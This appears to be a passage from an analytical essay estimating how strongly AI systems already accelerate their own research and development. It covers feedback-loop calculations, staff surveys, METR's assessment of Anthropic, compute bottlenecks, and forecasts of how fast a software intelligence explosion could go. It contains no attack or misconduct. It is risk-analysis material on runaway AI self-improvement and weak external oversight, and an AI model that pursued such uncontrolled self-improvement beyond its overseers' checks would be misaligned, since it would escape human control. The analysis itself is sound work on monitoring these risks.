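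The most direct challenge comes from the climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues, who put climate sensitivity at about 4.5 °C in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (Hansen, Kharecha et al., 2025). That is above the IPCC's likely range but within its very likely one. They argue that aerosols had been offsetting more greenhouse warming than the IPCC assumed, and that cleaner shipping fuel has begun to reduce this effect. Other climate scientists dispute the estimate. If Hansen is right about the aerosols, the net heating in Roe and Armour's formula was smaller than most researchers believed, so the same observed warming implies a higher climate sensitivity.

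## How strong is AI's self-improvement loop on present measurements?

AI researchers have less to go on than climate scientists had in 2007, because nobody has measured the strength of the self-improvement loop, L, directly. For the software loop alone, Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from its three factors, each of which needs different data:

L = returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

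In steady growth, the returns to research, r, equal the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Research effort combines staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending, which assumes that laboratories spend sensibly. If an extra dollar bought more progress when spent on chips than on salaries, a laboratory would move money to chips until the returns were equal, so each input's share of spending reflects how much it contributes to progress.

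To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they assume that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling training compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single score. Across past models, each doubling of training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 points. That rise has stayed nearly constant over many orders of magnitude of compute, and they consider capability's response to efficiency the best measured of the three factors.

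The hardest factor to estimate is how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable. Studies of AI's effect on productivity rarely report how much more capable the AI had become. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on this factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself.

### A threshold of 15 per cent

In their calibration, efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. Capability rises by 6.5 ECI points for each unit increase in the natural log of efficiency. L then reaches 1 if one extra ECI point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. By this measure, Anthropic would be at the threshold of L = 1 if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

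Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. At that time, researchers had not established that AI made engineers any faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

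### How firmly the calibration excludes 1

A gain of 9 per cent per point corresponds to an L of about 0.56. The table shows L under other inputs that Cunningham and colleagues cite. These values are calculated from those inputs and are not results from their paper.

| Change to the calibration | L |
|---|---|
| None (fourfold uplift over 16 points) | 0.56 |
| Uplift of 1.4 to 2 times, from METR's survey of technical workers | 0.14 to 0.28 |
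| Fourfold uplift applies only to people's work, a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| AI inference is 10 per cent of research spending and grows 100-fold every six months | 0.32 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |

Most of the changes lower L. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from people judging their own productivity and covers only their work, while the whole research effort also depends on compute. The 100-fold figure is OpenAI's, and it measures growth in the share of its research compute that went to internal coding assistants in the first half of 2026. If research inputs are growing that fast, the same progress implies lower returns. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of the budget such inference takes up, and because their figure for efficiency growth dates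 from 2024, so dividing it by newer inputs would make r look too low.

The last row changes one number, using a published estimate of progress across all of a laboratory's methods, and this puts the loop past the threshold. But that estimate, a tenfold annual gain in efficiency, doesn't fit well with the rest of the calibration. At 6.5 points per unit, it would add 15 ECI points a year, and training compute growing at its usual four- to fivefold pace would add about 10 more. Claude's score rose by only 16 points in more than a year. If efficiency does grow tenfold a year, each unit must be worth closer to 4 points, which makes L about 0.76.

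The rows are alternative assumptions with no probabilities attached, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. Much doubt remains even around the calibration's own central value. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three factors could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), and that the errors are independent. The product is then uncertain by a factor of about two. With a central value of 0.56, the chance that L exceeds 1 is about 20 per cent, and learning one factor exactly would lower it only to 16 per cent. With a central value of 0.28, the chance is about 4 per cent. Whether the fourfold uplift is real therefore matters more than whether the other two factors are precise.

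### AI's share of the research budget

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the response of research effort from the trade-off between AI quality and quantity, without relying on self-reported productivity. Older studies of AI performance imply that one extra ECI point is equivalent to running roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the same AI. How much those extra copies add to research depends on S, the share of research spending that goes to AI inference.

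With r at 1, this makes L between about 1 and 2 times S. If inference takes a tenth of the budget, L is only 0.1 to 0.2. For L to reach 1, inference would have to take at least half of the budget, and at the low end of the trade-off even the whole budget would not quite be enough. These are again calculations from the paper's inputs. The trade-off is the weakest input because it combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

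This route also leaves out the extra AI researchers that the same chips can run once software is more efficient. An appendix to the paper adds this as a second loop and shows that it can produce self-sustaining acceleration when the main loop is too weak to do so alone. If inference efficiency improves as fast as training efficiency, each tenth of the budget spent on inference adds another 0.1 to L, and the share needed to reach the threshold falls to between a third and a half.

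Extra AI researchers may contribute less than this arithmetic assumes. METR tested how well AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 for each one per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that the second loop is currently weak. However, the agents' result comes from a single run, and a stronger model might find improvements that this one missed.

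### Estimates of the returns to research

Studies of r differ on how fast software has improved and on what counts as research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects evidence on the rate of software improvement. Epoch estimated that the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. This estimate excludes improvements made after the initial training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts. The cost of running a model of a given quality has halved faster, about every 3.6 months, but part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settles on an estimate that efficiency doubles every six months, or quadruples each year.

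It then compares this pace with growth in the number of human researchers and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. But this conclusion depends heavily on both growth rates, as the following arithmetic shows.

| Annual growth in efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
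| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (largest training runs) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 4-fold | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

If research effort triples each year, Epoch's interval of 5 to 14 months alone gives values of r from about 0.5 to 1.5. This range is about as wide as the one Li and colleagues use, and both include 1.

r is hard to measure partly because AI research has no clear boundary. Language-model developers borrow ideas from computer vision and universities, so a count of papers or staff in one field misses some of the effort behind its progress. If outside research grows more slowly than the leading laboratories do, counting only the laboratories overstates the growth of research effort and makes r look too low. Counting every related paper has the opposite problem, because many contribute nothing to the models in question.

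Researchers have separately studied whether software progress would accelerate with a fixed human staff and no help from AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, neither the *Forethought* report nor a 2024 survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho finds that it would. This doesn't conflict with an r above 1, which leads to acceleration only when a growing number of AI systems do the research.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their finding that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Both could be true even if r is above 1, as they are for computer chips.

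The first two rows of the table come from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that algorithms for initial training had improved by about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. This difference casts doubt on every estimate of L, because the software loop assumes a fixed stock of compute, and much of the measured progress may have required growing training runs. If the small-scale rate applies to a laboratory with fixed compute, r falls to 0.4 and the calibration's L falls from 0.56 to about 0.2.

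### Compute for experiments

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute for the final training of released models, and the rest for experiments and other development work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill (2025) and Whitfill and Wu (2025) for the concern that a shortage of compute for experiments could stop the loop.

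The spending shares give a rough idea of the effect. If researchers make up a third of research effort and compute two thirds, doubling the number of researchers while compute stays fixed raises effort by only 26 per cent. If AI did all the researchers' work, L would then be r/3 instead of r, and every value in the last column of the table above would be below 1, including the one for tenfold growth.

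This assumes that an experiment always needs the same amount of compute. Forethought argues that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If each efficiency gain proportionally reduces the compute an experiment needs, the same chips can run more experiments. The two thirds of research effort that come from compute then grow along with the rest, and L equals r again. So the same estimate of r can imply a loop that fades quickly or one that sustains itself, depending on how large an experiment must be to give a useful result.

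Whitfill and Wu tried to test whether researchers can substitute for compute by examining how laboratories' use of each changed with their relative price. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive and note that it is unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments. The data look very different depending on the answer. If small experiments are informative, laboratories' supply of experimental compute has grown fast, but if experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, it may have shrunk. Training runs are growing 4.5-fold a year and the stock of chips 3.3-fold, so a laboratory whose compute grew at the same rate as the world's could run about a quarter fewer full-scale experiments each year.

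An AI researcher might also choose experiments better than people do and so need fewer. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers, Claude models released in 2025 did better half of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This is progress in judgement, but we can infer little from it about how much compute better judgement would save.

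### Surveys, code and unaided work

Staff surveys have produced by far the largest estimates of AI's contribution. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the estimate staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

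Taken literally, this might put the loop above the threshold. L reaches 1 if research effort doubles between two models and the newer one scores only 4.5 ECI points higher. If the gain applies to just a third of research effort, the score gap would have to be 1.5 points or less for L to reach 1.

METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for a company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited past research in which people judged such gains poorly.

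Code output is easier to count. Anthropic reports that the lines of code its engineers merge each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa of METR uses this kind of figure to infer how much faster the researchers have become. If people spent half their time coding and half on work that AI couldn't speed up, and every piece of code needed both, total output could at most double, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise would then mean that AI has sped up other work too, or that engineers now write a lot of code that adds little. Some of Kwa's colleagues dispute his assumptions and conclusion. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, because people write more code when it takes almost no effort.

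The futurist Ramez Naam argues in a September 2026 guest essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to an L between 0.1 and 0.2, close to the value above for a fourfold uplift that applies only to people's work.

Much of his case rests on OpenAI's record of how often its models finish real research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded 86 per cent of the time. If failures were independent, a chain of ten such tasks would succeed about 22 per cent of the time. The models could do tasks of roughly 15 minutes with 80 per cent reliability, and the figure was similar for July and for the first seven months of the year. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks of about three hours with the same reliability. Anthropic's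 chart of AI's role in its research showed Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of tasks, but completing none autonomously.

Naam adds in a later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the length of the tasks OpenAI's models can reliably complete grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts had predicted. He concedes that OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, so the two measures aren't directly comparable.

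Naam's evidence is strong evidence against the idea that AI can already do research alone. It is weaker evidence about L, which depends on how much a better model adds to the whole research effort, including the people in it. A model that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of a day. But as long as people have to step in that often, the loop can only go as far as their time allows.

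### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The newest evidence is also the closest to the research itself. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

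Anthropic's version of the ECI, called AECI, had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the interval understates the uncertainty, since the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR has two explanations for the 1.4 figure, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

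The estimates rose as newer models entered the data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5 times. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by including models that Anthropic had not released. According to thezvi, one can still argue from the released models alone that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends largely on a few unreleased models that outsiders can't test.

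A faster pace alone does not measure the loop's strength, because something other than AI could have caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

These figures allow a rough calculation of L. On a natural logarithmic scale, training compute had been contributing about 1.5 a year to progress and algorithmic efficiency about 1.1. If the total now grows 1.9 times as fast and compute contributes the same as before, efficiency must contribute 3.4. If AI caused 80 per cent of this increase, it accounts for 54 per cent of the current growth in efficiency. In steady growth, that share equals L. If the loop took effect only a year ago, its effect is still growing, and the formula for growth after a limited time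 gives a higher L.

| Pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | Implied annual growth in efficiency | L if growth is already steady | L if the loop took hold a year ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 6.5-fold | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 times | 8.5-fold | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 1.9 times | 31-fold | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 3 times | about 550-fold | 0.66 | 0.99 |

The last column assumes that research effort isn't duplicated (λ = 1) and that outside inputs triple each year. If λ were 0.5, the value in the third row would be 1.3, so METR's central estimate is consistent with a loop above or below the threshold. The third row's 0.54 is close to the 0.56 from the staff survey, but the match may well be a coincidence, since the survey figure probably overstates the uplift.

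The second column's efficiency growth of 31-fold a year is three times the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which is a reason for caution about the whole exercise. The calculation counts anything that raises the score as algorithmic efficiency, including better training data and closer tuning to the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate improvement in real work.

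That bias matters less for the loop than for AI's effect on everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and the software loop can sustain itself if only the narrow ones grow. AI could therefore get better at easily checked research at an accelerating rate while progressing much more slowly at jobs with no clear measure of success. It is unclear how much of AI research is easy to check. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, thinks a lot of it is, and expects AI to advance there as suddenly as it did in mathematics, by working persistently through many fairly easy improvements. The NanoGPT result suggests that the easy improvements can run out quickly.

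METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

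In its earlier public statement, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less cautious. It put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible, although the company thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be scientifically meaningful, but that difference can decide the outcome under a rule with a fixed threshold.

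## Can data gathered before a takeoff bound its top speed?

Even an exact value of L for 2026 would not bound the fast end of a forecast, because L could change by the time AI does all the research. Suppose two forecasters agree that L is 0.56 today and that efficiency triples each year, but one expects L to be 0.9 once AI does all the research and the other expects 1.3. Both assume that β is 1, that outside inputs stay fixed from that point, and that growth starts at today's pace. Over the next three years, efficiency rises 17-fold in the first forecast and about three million-fold in the second, where it becomes infinite less than two weeks later.

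The fast end of the forecast range depends on the strength of the feedback loop during the takeoff, the ceiling on progress, and the feedback delay. In Forethought's model of a software explosion, it also depends on how quickly returns fall when many researchers work in parallel. Data gathered before a takeoff come from a weaker loop, probably far below the ceiling, with delays that still depend on how fast people work.

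### Why past progress is hard to interpret

A loop just above the threshold behaves almost exactly like one just below it. In Burtsev's model, the lead that a laboratory gains from an unexpected improvement grows at a rate of roughly

v × σ × (R − 1) / (1 + v × σ × R × τ)

when R is close to 1. Here v is the pace of progress, σ the hardening of the frontier and τ the delay. With v at 1.1 a year, σ at 0.5 and a delay of six months, a lead of 10 per cent becomes 10.4 per cent after a year if R is 1.1, and 9.6 per cent if R is 0.9. That difference is far smaller than the errors in any existing estimate of AI progress. A steep benchmark trend doesn't settle the matter either, since a large budget can also produce one.

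The effects of staff, compute and efficiency on AI progress are also hard to separate because these inputs have grown together. Suppose all three have tripled every year. An analyst who attributes all the progress to staff gets the same perfect fit as one who attributes it all to compute. AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would have an L of 1 if the first analyst is right, but an L of zero if the second is right, because extra researchers would add nothing. Another decade of the same growth wouldn't show which analyst is right. Good results also attract money for more staff and chips, so causation runs in both directions.

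*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the problems with earlier estimates of the returns to research to this confusion. Shorter doubling times at the leading laboratories would be the most immediate evidence of a strong loop, but faster growth in compute for experiments could also cause them.

The forecast also concerns conditions that nobody has observed, with vast numbers of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips. What matters most there is how far extra researchers can make up for missing compute. A standard formula from economics describes this with a single number, ρ:

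research effort = (½ × researchers^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 0, taken as a limit, more researchers can always raise research effort. If ρ is negative, compute eventually limits how much they can raise it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the example of ρ = −0.2, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ, assuming fixed compute and no duplicated effort.

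| ρ | Speed with twice the researchers | With 10 times | With 100 times | With an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 7.7 | about 1,000 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Across the rows, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 33 to 41 per cent, but the top speed ranges from twice today's pace to no limit. The same post quotes Epoch as saying it knows of no good estimate of this parameter for AI research.

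A deeper objection, from a commenter on the LessWrong post, is that a takeoff may depend on some ability that AI can scale up but people barely can, such as forming good theories from very few experiments. If so, we couldn't learn about the takeoff from the returns to human research. The post's author replies that early in a takeoff AI systems will probably still work much like a large human staff, so poor returns to human labour would be evidence against a takeoff starting. That reply is reasonable for the start of a takeoff, but the fast end of the forecasts depends more on what happens later, and the objection is hard to answer for that stage.

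Loop strength also changes as AI takes over more tasks. Suppose a project needs all of its tasks done, and AI does its share instantly. Raising that share from 50 to 55 per cent makes the project 11 per cent faster, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent doubles its speed. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

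Well-informed people have already underestimated this change. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR estimated 1.9 times, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

### A ceiling stays hidden until late

An S-curve shows why early data can't put an upper limit on the ceiling. Suppose efficiency grows exponentially at first and then levels off:

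growth rate of A = g × (1 − A/ceiling)

The growth rate falls below g by the fraction of the ceiling already reached, so it is 1 per cent below g at 1 per cent of the ceiling and 10 per cent below at 10 per cent. If researchers can measure growth only to within 10 per cent, they can't detect the ceiling until efficiency reaches about a tenth of it. If efficiency had been tripling each year, its growth rate would then fall to half of g within another two years.

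Better measurement gives little extra warning. Reducing the error from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would reveal the ceiling at a hundredth of its level instead of a tenth, about two years sooner at the same pace. Actual errors are much larger than 10 per cent. Epoch's interval for the pace of algorithmic progress, for example, spans almost a factor of three.

Forethought's lower estimate puts the limit of software efficiency six orders of magnitude above its level when AI takes over the research. To detect that limit at that point, researchers would have to measure growth to one part in a million.

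The absence of a slowdown still sets a minimum for the ceiling. If growth is within 10 per cent of an exponential, the ceiling on this S-curve must be at least about ten times present efficiency. But limiting the fast end requires a maximum. Evidence from other fields has the same weakness. The LessWrong post lists neuroscience that points to much more efficient learning algorithms as something to watch for, and such a discovery would also only raise the minimum.

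Falling compute requirements can even distract from a ceiling on performance. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what effects this has had. One is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance. They warn that the compute needed to score 50 per cent on a benchmark could keep falling while the best achievable score stayed at 75 per cent.

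A different kind of ceiling would be visible much sooner. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder in proportion to the logarithmic distance covered, and with the exponent he uses, growth is 10 per cent slower after 5 per cent of the distance to the ceiling. If the ceiling were a millionfold above present efficiency, this would happen once efficiency had doubled, which takes about eight months if it triples each year. However, more staff and chips could hide the slowdown, ordinary diminishing returns could produce a similar one, and nobody knows which shape the real ceiling has.

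In a July note on the economics of self-improvement, METR (2026) examined several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and compute. It didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter chooses which input changes. Disclosure by companies would fill other gaps. Each kind of evidence bears on a different parameter:

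| Evidence | What it would narrow | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned staff and compute | How far researchers can replace compute | The ceiling, and the abilities of future AI |
| Ablations at several scales | How much past progress would have worked on fixed compute | Whether undiscovered improvements depend on scale in the same way |
| Research with deliberately older models | How strongly research effort responds to AI capability now | How strongly it will respond after further automation |
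| Spending shares | The growth of research effort, and so r | The ceiling and the delay |
| Repeated measurement of each model generation | The direction in which L is moving | Where L will stop |

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of research staff and experimental compute. They note that this would be expensive, and that AI labour could replace some of the staff. AI labour could also allow much larger increases in the number of researchers, so the experiment would need fewer teams. Suppose similar teams typically differ in output by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. An experiment that doubled the number of researchers would need more than 2,000 teams in each group to distinguish a ρ of −0.5 from a ρ of 0. With 100 times as many researchers, it would need about two teams in each group, because the predictions in the table of ρ then differ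 by a factor of three.

No company could hire that many people for a trial, but it could run that many copies of a model. The copies might duplicate one another's work, so a weak result wouldn't prove that compute was the bottleneck. Testing another group with more compute as well as more copies would help separate the two explanations.

The cheapest version is a survey. Cunningham and colleagues would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. If ρ is zero, the joint gain is the product of the two separate gains, for example 1.26 × 1.59 = 2. If managers expected to make 1.1 and 1.2 times as much progress from the separate doublings but twice as much from both together, their answers would suggest that each input was holding the other back. The survey's weakness is that managers would be guessing,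 and for a doubling even the true answers barely differ from one value of ρ to another.

In an ablation, researchers remove one innovation from a system and retrain it to measure the innovation's contribution. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A test at only the smaller size would have understated their advantage at the larger size by a factor of about four.

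Ablations at several sizes could separate the past gains that a laboratory could have made with fixed compute from those that needed larger training runs. Training old algorithms on new data, and new algorithms on old data, would help separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. This matters for the feedback loop because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, better filtering of pretraining data seems to be a one-time gain. Only a few companies can afford the training runs needed for tests at the largest scales.

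The results could also make the fast end of the forecast range faster. If small, short experiments reliably predicted what works in large models, automated researchers would need less compute for each idea and less time for each round, which would raise L and shorten the feedback delay.

### The value of an older model

The most useful experiment may be to make some teams work with an older AI model. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomized trial to measure how much extra AI capability raises productivity, which is the least certain part of their calculation. With their other inputs, a feedback loop at the threshold would make a team about 2.2 times as productive if its model scored five ECI points higher. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain over 16 points, which implies a factor of only 1.5 over five points. With the same variation between teams as before, a trial with about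 18 teams in each group could distinguish between these two factors.

A large laboratory could run a trial of that size, though its teams with older models would lose time against competitors. The trial would also have to measure finished research that improves later models, because measuring lines of code or a team's own sense of speed would bring back the problems of the existing surveys. Even a perfect result would describe only one pair of models at one stage of automation.

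### Disclosure and repeated measurement

The companies' accounts already contain some of the missing facts. The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds no systematic reporting on the share of AI research that is automated, the compute used for AI-run experiments, or the extent to which improvements come from AI's ideas. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models since 2024, staff numbers by role and seniority, and spending on experiments and AI inference over time.

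Knowing how research spending is split between staff and compute would narrow some quantities much more than others. Suppose staff double each year, compute grows 3.3-fold and efficiency triples. Then r is 1.07 if staff account for a third of research spending and 1.28 if they account for two thirds, so knowing the share makes little difference to r. But for AI researchers on fixed chips, L is the staff share times r when ρ is zero, which gives 0.36 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. One could also estimate the growth of research effort from total spending, but only after removing changes in prices. Cunningham and colleagues know of no suitable price index, since compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't.

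Companies may regard these figures as commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, perhaps with totals for the whole industry. Such totals would also help because the loop can run through several laboratories at once. Burtsev extends his model to show that laboratories can sustain an acceleration together by learning from one another, even if each laboratory's own loop would fade. Suppose each of three laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own work and gains another 0.25 from each of the other two. The industry's number is then 1.1, although an audit of any one laboratory's internal loop would give 0.6.

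Burtsev thinks the most informative signal is whether each gain in AI research ability is getting better at producing the next. Checking this requires repeating the same measurement on every generation of models, and generations now come quickly. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. It says outsiders learned about them only from METR's investigation in November.

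A trend in L may still become clear too late. Suppose L rises by 0.05 with each generation and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1. Measurements from six generations would be needed to put the trend two standard errors above zero. By then, a loop that began at 0.8 would have reached 1.05. Smaller errors would help, as would measuring models before their release.

### Warning signs

If progress kept accelerating after the supply of chips stopped keeping up, that would be strong evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because extra compute could no longer explain the acceleration. The LessWrong post's author would find this convincing. It would be weaker evidence if laboratories with little compute kept pace with rivals that have more. Academic groups with a few processors, or Chinese laboratories under effective export restrictions, could show how much progress is possible without large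 experiments.

The division of work between people and AI is also worth tracking. Chan and colleagues propose comparing teams of people, AI systems alone, and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams across a wide range of them, human time would no longer limit the loop. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report on METR's investigation, says that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training. METR did see some signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

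Other popular indicators are less reliable. Hiring could continue until late in the shift to AI labour, so staff numbers may not give early warning, since Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable just before full automation. Large gains in coding are also weak evidence about later returns, since the LessWrong post's author expects judgement about which research to pursue to be the main constraint once AI writes all the code. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. That figure measures how work is divided and can't be converted into L without knowing how much the supervised work speeds up the rest.

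The absence of a takeoff is only limited reassurance. As the commenter on the LessWrong post argues, when a new level of AI fails to start one, we learn that this level isn't enough, but the next might be. The probability of a takeoff should fall with each failure, though perhaps slowly. The post's author expects some evidence within a year of January 2026 and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030.

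Companies have also not decided what they would do about a warning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that it is unclear what values of these metrics would indicate too much risk, and that Anthropic, which publishes several of them, has not proposed levels that would trigger limits. The older-model trial is unusual in having a natural threshold, a gain in research productivity of about 15 per cent per ECI point. A company could commit in advance to acting on that threshold, with a margin for error, although crossing it would not put an upper limit on the speed that followed.

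## What do published forecasts put at the fast end, and has it narrowed?

No measurement yet gives an upper limit on takeoff speed, so forecasters set one by assumption. They may assume a ceiling on how far software can improve, a minimum time for each round of improvement, or a maximum value for an input. Changing that assumption shows how much of a forecast's fast end depends on evidence.

### Davidson's 2023 model

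The history starts with Davidson's compute-centric report of 2023, which modelled chips and investment as well as software. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that later built its own model, summarises the algorithm in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Davidson divides AI research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. The automated work adds to research input, the research equation turns that input into better software, and effective compute rises again.

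Takeoff speed in this model depends heavily on a forecast of how much more effective compute AI will need to do all tasks than to do 20 per cent of them.

The main model wasn't designed for the period after full automation. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) reports that Davidson gave a 65 per cent chance that software progress would then accelerate by itself. If it did, his median estimate was a gain of two to three orders of magnitude in effective compute.

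By default, the model caps software efficiency gains at a factor of a trillion. GATE, a later Epoch AI model that builds on Davidson's, caps them at 10,000, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low. The two ceilings differ by a factor of 100 million, and progress so far is compatible with both.

### Forethought's simulation

Davidson returned to the period after full automation in August 2025, in the Forethought paper on how quick and big a software explosion would be, written with Houlden. Their simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. The company's compute stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks. The simulation repeats a few steps:

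1. Take the recent pace, at which software doubles every three months, and divide that time by an initial speed-up. Software counts as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.
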